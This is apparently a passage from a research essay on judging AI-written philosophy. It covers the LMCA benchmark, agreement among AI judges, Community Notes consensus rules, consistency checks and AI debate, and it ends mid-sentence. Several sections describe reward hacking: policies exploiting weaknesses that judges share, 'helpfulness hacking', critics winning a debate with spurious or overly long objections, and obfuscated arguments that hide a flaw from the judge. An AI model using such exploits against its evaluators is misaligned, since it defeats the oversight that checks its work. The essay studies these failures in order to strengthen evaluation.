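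In one case, raters held opposite views about whether a critique's conclusion was correct, but after discussion they agreed closely on how strong the critique was. By contrast, the dualist and the physicalist imagined earlier each accepted whatever supported their own side. A single critique is weak evidence, but it shows that evaluators with a detailed rubric don't always reward the conclusion they like.

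Large disagreements between raters most often came from different readings of a text and different standards for how much detail a refutation needs. Raters also disagreed about how much credit to give when a critique written by a language model stated a correct point and then added an explanation suggesting that the model hadn't understood it. A charitable expert can supply the missing argument without noticing, which can reward a policy for hinting at good objections instead of making them.

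The raters narrowed most of the large gaps to 0.3 or less, but three remained. One was over a critique of the view that only other people's active interference can reduce someone's freedom, so poverty doesn't. According to the critique, it's odd to say that someone whose government removed their legs at birth is unfree to walk, but someone born without legs isn't. Three raters gave the critique an overall rating between 0.70 and 0.78, and Cooper gave it 0.35. A critique like this depends on how the reader reacts to a case, as trolley problems do, and the rubric can't determine what that reaction should be.

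### What a perfect score would mean

Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the paper and all but 16 of the 1,461 in the August 2026 version. That version contains 2,140 ratings in total, so at least 782 critiques, over half, have only one rating. For most of LMCA, then, AI judges are compared with one person's opinion. If only Cooper had rated the critique about freedom, its target would be 0.35 instead of 0.63, the average of the four raters.

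Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports LMCA scores on its website. Each score is 100 times the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings. Based on how much the experts agree with each other, the researchers estimate that the best possible judge would score about 85, because the experts' ratings contain some noise that no judge could predict.

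Splitting the ratings into parts shows what that ceiling leaves out. Suppose each rating is the sum of true quality, shared error and private error, and that these are unrelated. A judge that reproduced everything except the private errors would have a correlation with the ratings of

√(share of variance that isn't private error).

A correlation of 0.85 therefore implies that 0.85², or about 72%, of the variance is common to the raters and 28% is specific to individual raters. We can't tell from the raters' agreement how much of that 72% is true quality and how much is shared error. If shared error were 10% of the total variance, true quality would account for 62%, and a judge that measured it perfectly would have a correlation of √0.62, or about 0.79, and score 79. A judge that had also learned the raters' shared errors would score 85.

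An AI judge that understood philosophy better than the raters could therefore score lower than one that imitated them. This matters little while models make mistakes like the one about Aunt Dahlia, where the experts have a clear argument for their view, but it will matter more as scores approach the maximum. Finding the mistakes the raters share would take people with different training, and all the frequent raters so far are coauthors of the paper.

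### Scores up to August 2026

The paper tested models from 2025 by how well they ranked critiques of the same position. For each pair that a judge put in the wrong order, the error was the difference between Cooper's two ratings, so confusing an excellent critique with a worthless one counted far more than misordering two of similar quality. GPT-5 had the lowest average error, 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Newer and larger models usually did better. But only a few leading models predicted the overall ratings with less squared error than always guessing the dataset's average of a little over 0.3. Many weaker models could rank critiques to some extent but judged the quality of individual critiques poorly.

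Letting the 2025 models reason at length before answering sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, mostly by small amounts. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers had trained this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it didn't carry over to philosophy.

Models have improved since then. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combine LMCA with two other tests in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. LMCA counts for 60% of the index, a test of whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are logically consistent for 20%, and 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory for the other 20%. With a ceiling of 85 on LMCA and 100 on the others, the best possible index score is about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

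On August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6 ± 2.1. Even with perfect scores on the other two tests, it would need about 56 on LMCA to reach that total, and Cooper and colleagues say the best LMCA scores are still well below 85. Index scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. If that continues, models will begin to reach the LMCA ceiling around August 2027. The decision theory questions, which have definite answers, already leave little room for improvement, since Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of them right.

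### Training a judge to reject worthless critiques

Developers can train a model specifically to judge philosophy instead of waiting for general progress. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, an August 2026 report by researchers working on LMCA, describes training Qwen 3.6-27B, an openly available model, directly on the expert ratings. The model had to answer with a single digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning first. Its rating was the average of the digits, weighted by the probability it gave each one. Training moved the probability towards the expert's rating and penalised near misses only lightly, since the experts are themselves uncertain.

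They repeated this with five different divisions of the data into training and test sets. In all five, the trained model ranked unseen critiques better than the original model did, and it closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. The table shows the results on one test set for critiques the expert rated 0.1 or lower.

| Author of the worthless critique | Number | Original model's average rating | Rated 0.9 or more by original model | Rated 0.9 or more by trained model |
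|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The original model gave top marks to about 17 of the 58 worthless critiques by language models and 4 of the 42 by people. Qwen may have rated the AI-written critiques higher because of their fluent, confident style. But the researchers point out that the two groups entered the dataset differently. Cooper and colleagues had their best AI judges rate a large number of critiques from language models, then kept many on which the judges disagreed and some that the judges rated highly, including some that didn't deserve it. The AI-written critiques were therefore more likely to be ones that AI judges overrate, whatever their style.

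This makes the table a poor comparison of human and AI writing, but more useful to a developer worried about optimization. Keeping critiques that a judge rates highly is a mild form of best-of-n. The researchers had not selected these critiques to fool Qwen, yet Qwen overrated many of them. If the selection explains the gap, critiques that appealed to some AI judges also appealed to another, as we would expect if the judges share a weakness. If the gap comes from style instead, other models may well have the same weakness.

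The human ratings may also have contributed. The raters didn't see who had written a critique, but Cooper and colleagues say the raters could often tell when a language model had. They also warn that a model could do well on LMCA in meaningless ways, because AI-written critiques are disproportionately weak and long ones by the researchers are nearly always strong. For example, a judge might learn to mark down anything that sounds like AI.

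To test for this, the researchers had the judges rate reworded versions of the critiques. The trained model kept its advantage, so it hadn't merely memorised phrases from the training data. But the original model's ratings also barely changed, so whatever led it to overrate worthless critiques mostly survives rewording. For example, the objection that premise 1 contains an "ought" would sound like a familiar diagnosis however it was phrased, and a judge could be relying on such cues both before and after training.

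Translating the critiques into Mandarin gave a less clear result. On two of the five test sets, the trained model did worse than the original. The researchers thought they might have stopped training too early, so they repeated one of the five runs with four times as many passes through the data.

| Ranking error on one test set | Original model | 3 passes | 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
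| Mandarin | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

After the longer training, the model did almost equally well in both languages, even though the researchers had trained it on only 262 critiques instead of 343. If a few hundred examples can halve a judge's error, the model probably already had much of the ability it needed but had not been using it. Needing so few examples helps developers, because an expert takes about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short philosophical critique.

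### Speeches by people and by GPT-4.1

LMCA tests judges on arguments that experts have rated for quality. Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, show what can happen when judges score newer and more polished writing without such a check. They started with 631 opening speeches for debates on topics such as fuel taxes, 152 by expert human debaters and the rest by various older computer systems. Fifteen members of the public had rated each speech from 1 to 5. Many AI judges agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

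The better judges weren't easily impressed by machine-written text in general. An older system based on GPT-2 produced speeches that sound like a debater's but make little sense. One speech on raising the fuel tax proposes to fight climate change by giving power to "the people who live on the ground". The largest Qwen judge gave this system's speeches about 1.5 on average, nearly two points less than the public did. This suggests that a strong AI judge can be harder to fool with fluent prose than a human crowd, at least when the argument is this bad.

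Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 speeches on the same topics, and five of the best AI judges all rated them above the expert debaters' speeches. No people rated the new speeches, so they may really have been better. But the comparison favoured GPT-4.1 in ways unrelated to argument. The debaters' speeches were transcripts of live talks, while GPT-4.1 wrote neat paragraphs with an introduction, three arguments and a summary. One of the judges was GPT-4.1-mini, which might favour text from a closely related model, although judges from other companies also rated GPT-4.1's speeches higher.

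In their explanations, the judges often praised the GPT-4.1 speeches for being coherent. Coherence is reasonable to reward when judging whether a speech makes a good opening, but it doesn't show whether the arguments are sound. A philosophy essay could similarly gain marks for clear signposting and a tidy list of replies to objections.

### Several judges instead of one

Sternlicht and colleagues also tested whether combining judges improved their agreement with human ratings. Three weak judges had rank correlations with the public's average ratings of 0.38, 0.38 and 0.40 individually, and 0.45 combined. Fifteen strong judges ranged from 0.53 to 0.66 individually, and combined they reached 0.66, the same as the best of them alone. The strong judges mostly made the same mistakes, so they could do little to correct one another, much as Kohli found with sentence labelling. Combining them still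 meant that the researchers didn't need to know which judge was best.

Studies of other subjects without answer keys suggest that AI judges often share a point of view. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges of legal reasoning agreed with each other far more than the human annotators did, but their scores followed a pattern shared by the models rather than the humans' judgment. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared 26 AI judges with three human examiners on essays from the Thai bar exam. On the contested essays, two examiners marked by one reading of the rules and the third by another. Of the AI judges, 22 leaned towards the majority and only one came close to the third examiner. A developer who added more AI judges would have heard the minority view less often than one who asked the three examiners.

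How closely AI judges agree with people depends on what they are judging. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five AI judges and three people rated the same answers to questions about culture. On the general quality of an answer, AI judges agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with each other. On two more subjective criteria, the figures were 58% and 66%. Rating philosophical arguments probably involves both kinds of judgment, since spotting a false premise is less subjective than deciding how much an intuition should count.

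An AI judge can also agree with experts more than they agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared ten pairs of research reports, with five experts for each pair. Two experts agreed 58% of the time, while an AI judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time. Two experts would agree 58% of the time if each independently chose the better-supported report with probability 0.7 (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). A judge that always chose that report would then agree with each expert 70% of the time. The AI judge was close to this limit, although with only ten pairs its true rate could be from 54% to 80%.

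Nobody has reported a similar test of a panel on LMCA. A simple version would take the critiques that experts consider worthless and check whether several leading judges give high marks to the same ones. The best evidence so far is indirect, and comes from Qwen's high ratings for critiques that other judges had helped to select.

### When a policy writes for the judge

All of these tests used arguments that already existed. The researchers who trained Qwen say the next step is to train another model to write critiques that their judge rates highly, and see whether that model's reasoning really improves. They expect reward hacking, in which the model exploits the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better, to be a major challenge.

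Their results so far give little indication of how well the judge would perform against a policy under strong selection. Such a policy will produce critiques near the top of the scale, where the judge has to distinguish excellent objections from ones that only look excellent, but training mainly taught it to recognise bad critiques. In the creative writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, judges that were more accurate on a fixed set of stories did not reliably train better writers. A few hundred ratings, nearly all by one person, are also a narrow basis for judging whatever critiques a policy might produce.

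Cooper and colleagues have a method that a developer could use for this experiment. They ask one model to write a new critique of a position from LMCA, then show a second model the rubric and three rated critiques of the same position and ask it to rate the new one. They report that the second model's ratings are fairly accurate. So far they have used the method to measure how well models argue. If a developer used it to choose the best of 1,000 critiques, the experts would need to rate some of the chosen critiques as well as typical ones, because a judge that rates typical critiques accurately can still overrate the ones it chooses.

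Human philosophers will soon judge some AI-written work. The *AI Philosophy Competition* accepted essays on any philosophical topic until October 31, 2026, provided that AI had written most of the text. The judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027. Each entrant could submit up to three essays and had to explain how they produced them. If some used AI judges to choose among many drafts, the philosophers' verdicts could give an early sign of whether this selection finds better essays or only ones that AI judges prefer.

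## What is gained and lost by requiring opposed evaluators to agree?

A developer who doesn't fully trust any single judge may still learn something when judges who usually disagree reach the same verdict. If a dualist and a physicalist both approve an essay, loyalty to one school can't explain both votes. The strictest version of this test accepts an essay only if every member of a varied panel approves it, much as the minimum rule accepts only what every reward model scores highly. This blocks many exploits, but it can also favour an exploit that works on every judge over a good but unfamiliar argument.

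### Five judges who must all approve

Suppose five judges vote independently on each argument. A sound but unfamiliar argument convinces each judge with probability 0.8. An argument that exploits a blind spot only some judges have convinces each with probability 0.3, and one that exploits a weakness they all share convinces each with probability 0.9.

| Argument | One judge | At least three of five | At least four of five | All five |
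|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound but unfamiliar | 80% | 94% | 74% | 33% |
| Exploit of private weaknesses | 30% | 16% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Exploit of a shared weakness | 90% | 99% | 92% | 59% |

Requiring unanimity stops nearly every exploit of weaknesses that the evaluators don't share, while majority rule lets about one in six through. But unanimity also rejects two thirds of the sound arguments, and it leaves the exploit of a shared weakness almost twice as likely as a sound argument to pass. Under majority rule, the two are almost equally likely to pass.

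Under unanimity, each extra judge multiplies an argument's chance of passing by that judge's probability of accepting it. If each judge accepts the sound argument with probability 0.8 and the shared exploit with probability 0.9, the sound argument's chance of passing is (0.8/0.9)ᵏ times the exploit's for k judges, which is 0.55 times for five judges and 0.31 times for ten. Adding judges amplifies whatever preference the individual judges already have. If each judge accepted the sound argument with probability 0.95, it would pass five judges 77% of the time, more often than the exploit. Unanimity therefore disadvantages sound arguments that are slightly harder to accept than a good trick, and these are likely to include unfamiliar ones.

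Whether a unanimity rule or a majority rule approves a higher proportion of sound arguments depends on how common shared exploits are. Suppose the panel sees 100 sound arguments, 100 exploits of private weaknesses, and five shared exploits. Then 91% of the arguments approved under unanimity are sound, compared with 82% under majority rule. With 100 shared exploits instead of five, the proportion falls to 36% under unanimity and 45% under majority rule. The two rules perform equally well at about 22 shared exploits.

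Training a policy against the panel tends to produce more shared exploits. When the reward requires unanimity, a shared exploit earns approval 59% of the time and a sound argument 33%, so reinforcement learning pushes the policy strongly towards the exploit. Under majority rule, the difference is only five percentage points. A rule that works well for screening essays written by people could therefore work badly as a training target.

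### How Community Notes measures agreement across groups

The best-known working system of this kind is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to all its users only if raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful.

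Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the algorithm under the system's original name. It predicts the rating that user u will give to note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The term μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how generous this rater is. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness to people regardless of viewpoint. A note qualifies for display if iₙ is at least 0.40.

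Nobody tells the algorithm which raters are on the left or right. It estimates every number from the ratings, by minimising the squared errors of its predictions plus a penalty for large values:

0.15 × (iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + 0.03 × (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The penalty on the first group is five times as heavy, so the algorithm attributes approval to shared viewpoint wherever it can. A note gets a high iₙ only if raters at different points on the line like it.

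In a simplified example without the penalty, 80% of raters belong to one camp, with fᵤ = 1, 20% belong to another, with fᵤ = −1, and μ + iᵤ is 0.3 for every rater.

| Note | Larger camp: share rating it helpful | Smaller camp: share rating it helpful | All raters | fₙ | iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% | 84% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| B | 80% | 70% | 78% | 0.05 | 0.45 |

An earlier version of the system recommended any note that at least 84% of raters found helpful, so it would have chosen A and not B. The newer algorithm chooses B and not A. In this example, iₙ depends on the plain average of the two camps' approval, however large each camp is. This standard is much less strict than unanimity, since a note that pleased all of one camp and 40% of the other would just reach 0.40. The penalty makes the actual test harder to pass, and X has added other conditions.

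Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the change in a December 2021 survey of its users. People who saw notes chosen by the new kind of algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Republicans found the new selection about 10 percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Democrats about three points. The researchers had used this survey to choose among algorithms, which tends to exaggerate the winner's results. In a second survey, with different notes, the reduction was 26%.

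### Accuracy, coverage and delay

Notes that pass the test are mostly accurate, at least on COVID-19. According to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), medical professionals rated 205 notes on the subject and found 97% of them accurate.

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, got a less favourable result when they checked whether notes' sources supported them. They had GPT-4.1 compare 634 health notes that the crowd had found helpful with the pages each note cited. The sources were relevant for 89% of the notes, but only 75% of all the notes also represented them faithfully. One note answered a false claim about COVID-19 vaccines and heart disease by linking to a page that did not mention the vaccines. The two results are compatible, because a note can be true even if its link doesn't support it. Wu and colleagues conclude that voters often reward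 fluent writing over factual rigour, though many voters may not have opened the link. In either case, raters with different politics overlooked the same defect.

Few Community Notes win enough agreement to be displayed. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 10.0% of them, and 30.2% of those later lost their helpful status, partly because people who usually disagreed with the note's author added negative ratings once it was public. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked X's chatbot, Grok, to verify, and found a displayed note on 3.3%. Many of the others needed no correction, since Grok judged about half of the posts accurate when it gave a clear verdict.

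Disagreement explains only part of this low coverage. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), from X's Community Notes team, report that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than the ten ratings in effect needed for display. A developer who pays a panel to read every essay would avoid this shortage of ratings.

The process is also slow for social media. In Wu and colleagues' health data, the first note typically appeared 10.4 hours after the post, and a verdict took another 7.2 hours. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, cite a finding that a note reduces reposts by about half if X attaches it within 12 hours, but by less than 10% after about 48 hours. Delay would matter much less for a philosophical essay, which can wait weeks for a verdict.

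Deciding who counts as opposed is a harder problem for a philosophical panel. The algorithm places everyone on one line, which closely matches left–right politics. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, added a second line, refitted the algorithm to 212.9 million ratings, and found another division, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. The one-line version scores these more divisive notes as slightly unpopular with everyone, which hides the fact that one side supported them.

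A developer who chose philosophers for their opposing moral theories could make the same mistake. The philosophers might also disagree about whether intuitions about cases are evidence at all. If those on one side of that disagreement rejected an essay, the developer could misread the low score as a general judgment that the essay was weak.

### AI notes tuned to raters' approval

In September 2025 X began letting AI systems propose notes, while people still rated them. A few months earlier, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) had proposed training such systems on the raters' feedback. A reward model would predict how various kinds of user would rate a draft, calculate the iₙ those ratings would produce, and use it as the reward.

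The team, which included members of X's Community Notes staff, also warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write polished notes that win approval but mislead. The danger could grow as models get better at producing solid-looking evidence for nearly any claim. They also expected simple versions of the method to produce bland, "optimally inoffensive" notes. Their suggestions include rewarding new approaches as well as predicted approval, and having AI systems debate a note's merits in front of the rater.

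X now runs a system with much of this design. Miller and colleagues report that their Community Writer produced 52% of the notes X displayed in June 2026. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok trained on what people had previously found helpful. For each post, the system takes up to three drafts from each model and keeps the one that another model scores as most likely to seem helpful. It also predicts which posts are likely to get an approved note and skips many of the others. Later it deletes notes whose first ratings are poor.

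This system combines training on approval with a small best-of-n, and politically opposed people are the final judges. Some of its filters check evidence, for example by comparing images in a post with screenshots of the cited page. But Miller and colleagues measure success by how many notes raters approve, how fast the notes appear and how few ratings they use. For accuracy they cite the study of COVID-19 notes, published in 2024, before AI systems could submit notes this way, so their results don't show whether accuracy has kept up with approval.

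Some results are encouraging. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) put 1,614 AI-written notes on X, and left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated them higher on average than human notes. In a separate test by Wu and colleagues, annotators compared 100 pairs of health notes and preferred the one by OpenAI's o3 model 87% of the time. The AI notes may simply have been better. However, neither AI writer was trained on raters' approval, so the results can't show what such training does.

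Raters have also stopped some plain mistakes. The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI-written note that misdated footage of an October 2025 protest in Boston to 2017. The note never won approval, although a screenshot of it spread widely. Raters also blocked a note that called President Trump a "private citizen" during his second term. Readers of any political view can catch errors like these by looking up a date.

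### Agreement without a fact to look up

When raters on the left and right both approve a note with a good link, the most likely explanation is often that the link supports the note. Raters seem to rely on good sources. In *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, 12.7% of notes that cited professional fact-checkers earned helpful status, compared with 8.1% of other notes.

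Citing a source can't settle whether only beings who can suffer have moral status. If a utilitarian and a Kantian both approve of an essay arguing for this view, the argument may be sound, or it may appeal to something they both like. The second explanation is a serious possibility because people who disagree often respond similarly to the same message.

The algorithm can't distinguish between these explanations. If a developer fitted it to philosophers' ratings of essays, the product fᵤ · fₙ would capture approval that depended on a rater's school, but any error that all the schools share would stay in iₙ. Community Notes has the same limitation, but its raters or outside researchers can often check a note against a record.

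Opposed judges have one advantage over judges picked at random, which is that for most contested conclusions, at least one of them wants to find a fault and may notice a gap that friendly readers missed. Chuai and colleagues report that contributors on X tend to write notes on posts by people from the other political side. The benefit is greatest when both sides can clearly see the fault once someone points it out.

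The same motive can lead judges to reject good work for being incomplete. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that when a claim was harder to verify, raters were slightly more likely to complain that a note about it missed key points, but no more likely to call the note incorrect. This effect could matter more in philosophy, if it carries over, because almost every argument leaves out something that an opponent considers essential. A policy trained against such a panel might learn to mention every school's favourite objection briefly instead of developing one argument fully. If it could choose its topics, it might also avoid contested ones, as the Community Writer skips posts where approval is unlikely.

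### The cost to unorthodox arguments

An unorthodox argument often threatens one school of thought in particular. Suppose five judges vote independently. Four each accept the argument with probability 0.9, and the fifth, whose life's work it would undermine, accepts it with probability 0.1. The argument passes 95% of the time under majority rule, but less than 7% of the time if all five must agree.

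The history of necessity in twentieth-century philosophy offers a possible example. Rudolf Carnap and W. V. Quine disagreed for decades about whether some statements are true purely because of what their words mean. Yet neither accepted that an object could have some of its properties necessarily, however anyone described it. Carnap explained necessity through meaning. Quine distrusted that explanation, but he also wrote in 1953 of the "metaphysical jungle" of Aristotelian essentialism.

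Saul Kripke defended the rejected idea in lectures at Princeton in 1970, later published as *Naming and Necessity*. He argued, for example, that water is necessarily H₂O, even though people could learn this only by investigation. The lectures became some of the most influential work in modern philosophy, and many philosophers came to accept necessary properties of this kind, though Quine never did. Kripke needed only enough philosophers to take his argument seriously. Under a unanimity rule, a 1950s panel that included Carnap and Quine would probably have rejected it, even though the panelists would have looked expert and thoroughly opposed to each other.

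Later acceptance doesn't prove that Kripke was right, since it is another form of approval. Some of the lectures' arguments about names rest on cases where people's intuitions vary, such as the story of Gödel and Schmidt. One revived position also can't show how often a strict panel would be wrong, because philosophers have rejected many other ideas that nobody has had reason to revive. But a developer who wants AI to contribute new philosophy would want arguments like Kripke's to reach readers.

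More is lost if evaluators can be penalised for dissenting. In September 2022 Community Notes began scoring raters on whether their ratings matched the eventual verdict on a note, and used the score to decide who could write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings from before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between ratings and shared viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The system also opened to many more users that autumn, which may explain part of the shift, but established raters shifted more than new ones.

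A developer who scored philosophers by their agreement with the panel would give an early supporter of an argument like Kripke's a reason to vote against it. The panel would then agree more often, but its agreement would be weaker evidence of the argument's quality.

When raters disagree, Community Notes is more lenient than a simple veto would be. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the policy institute R Street, explains that a note supported mostly by one side stays undecided instead of being labelled "not helpful", so later raters can still get it approved. A panel judging philosophical essays could likewise keep those that divide it for further reading, and require unanimity only for conclusions that someone plans to act on. That would help with existing essays, but if training rewarded only unanimous approval, a model would still learn not to write new ones that divide the panel.

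## Which checks fail differently from approval?

A panel of judges with opposing views still only measures whether an argument convinces them. A developer could add a check that measures something else, such as whether the model contradicts itself when it discusses the same premises in another conversation. This check doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as the bad arguments it misses are different from the ones the panel misses.

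Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each judge accepts a sound but unfamiliar argument 80% of the time and an argument that exploits a weakness they share 90% of the time. If two judges must both approve, the sound argument passes 64% of the time and the exploit 81%. Suppose instead that a different check replaces the second judge, and that it passes 90% of sound arguments and 50% of exploits, independently of the first judge's decision. The sound argument then passes 72% of the time and the exploit 45%.

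### Consistency and proof

Logical consistency is the easiest of these checks to automate. Cooper and colleagues measure it with ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), the consistency test in their Conceptual Reasoning Index. In one kind of test, they ask one copy of a model for the probability of a claim A and another copy for the probability that A and B are both true. The answers should satisfy

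P(A) ≥ P(A and B),

because A is true whenever A and B both are. For example, a model might give a 20% chance that fish are conscious, while another copy gives a 30% chance that fish are conscious and people have duties to them. Whatever the truth about fish, these answers can't both be right, and their errors must add up to at least 10 percentage points. Nobody has to find anything convincing to establish this.

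ACCoRD contains almost 14,000 constraints of 18 types, each about probabilities or preference orderings. Models wrote them and an automated process screened them, but the index uses only the 567 that the researchers checked themselves. In August 2026 the best models still fell well short of perfect consistency.

A developer could apply the same idea to an essay by asking separate copies of a model about each premise and about the conclusion, without showing them the essay. If three premises together imply the conclusion, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. To be consistent, copies that give each premise a 95% chance of being true must give the conclusion at least 85%. If they give it 40%, at least one of the figures is wrong. If a premise that seemed obvious in the essay gets only 50%, the essay's presentation may have made it seem more likely than it is.

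But consistent beliefs can still be false. Bentham's Bulldog notes that careful reflection might only make a reasoner's beliefs more coherent, so a reasoner with the wrong starting points would still be wrong. A dualist and a physicalist could both pass every test in ACCoRD. A model trained on consistency can also remove a contradiction by changing either answer. In the fish example, lowering the second figure to 20% earns the same reward as raising the first to 30%, even if only one of these changes brings the model closer to the truth.

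Formal proofs impose a similar constraint on readers. *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that AI search for proofs that derive a controversial conclusion from reasonable-looking axioms. A reader must then accept the conclusion or give up an axiom, although the proof can't show which. The writer had Claude attempt three such proofs and found only one somewhat interesting. Another depended entirely on how Claude had defined a key term, and the third was a special case of a theorem that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. A commenter said that the somewhat interesting proof included an axiom it never used.

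A proof can rule out invalid steps in an argument. People still have to judge whether the definitions capture what they care about and whether the axioms are true, and a persuasive writer can influence both judgments.

### Critics and debate

In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. One debater has an incentive to point out the flaw in a bad argument, so the judge doesn't have to find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One AI writes the code and another claims that a certain function gives the wrong result. They narrow the dispute to which version of a software library the program uses, which a person can check without reading the rest of the code.

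In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in short turns, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy barely changed (51.3% to 48.8%). The advantage of debate is less certain than these figures suggest, because the debate group started ten points lower and finished only nine points higher. With 507 people spread over five experiments, a nine-point gap could be chance.

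AI judges had mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the fall narrowly missed statistical significance. Adding more AI judges didn't reliably help. Carro and colleagues did find one benefit of using diverse judges. When similar judges discussed a case, those in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one, but in diverse panels they were more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one.

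*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a critic still helps when a policy trains against the judge. The policy, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Flash Lite, judged whether each answer was right. In the debate version, the same policy also wrote critiques, and the two roles split the reward. For example, if six of eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

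Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the policy's accuracy fell. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy then stayed near that peak. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the solver reply to the critique made up for this.

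However, the critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs, the judge favoured length, so the critic's critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They think debate training will probably produce a critic that exploits the judge unless developers restrict the players, and they cite a parallel experiment in which a critic won with spurious objections.

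In philosophy, such an objection could resemble the first critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument. Claude Opus 4 rated that critique 0.9, although the experts thought it worthless. A critic trained to convince that judge would be rewarded for continuing to use it. A rebuttal might expose the mistake, but only if the judge found the rebuttal more convincing than the critique. Debate therefore still depends partly on approval, because either side can benefit from the judge's weaknesses.

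Word limits can also rule out good critiques in philosophy. The good critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument would fit in 150 words, but one critique in Cooper and colleagues' dataset is more than 200 words long. It argues that approval voting (where people vote for as many candidates as they like) still rewards strategic voting, and it needs the space for an example of a voter who likes two candidates and hates a third. All four raters considered it almost entirely correct.

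The evidence for debate also comes mostly from questions that have answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that many experiments give the judge too little evidence to decide alone, for instance by hiding a passage that the debaters can read and quote. In a philosophical essay, the whole argument is usually on the page, so a critic can help only by pointing out something the judge has overlooked.

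### Flaws that nobody can locate

A critic fails as a check when it can't find the flaw in an argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes an obfuscated argument as one with a flaw that neither debater can find using a feasible amount of computation, an idea it credits to Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard subquestions, knowing that one of the answers must be wrong but not which. If the opponent has to identify the mistake to win, the bad argument goes unrefuted. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments.

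The paradox of the heap has a similar structure. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. It seems to follow that the single grain left after 9,999 removals is also a heap. Almost everyone rejects the conclusion, but nobody can say at which grain the argument fails.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate to deal with this problem. A prover divides a claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each a probability. To win, the prover must pick an estimate and show that it is wrong in a particular direction. An estimator that can't find the flaw can therefore still win by doubting many steps slightly. If it gives each removal of a grain a 99.9% chance of leaving a heap, and treats the steps as independent, the whole chain has a probability of

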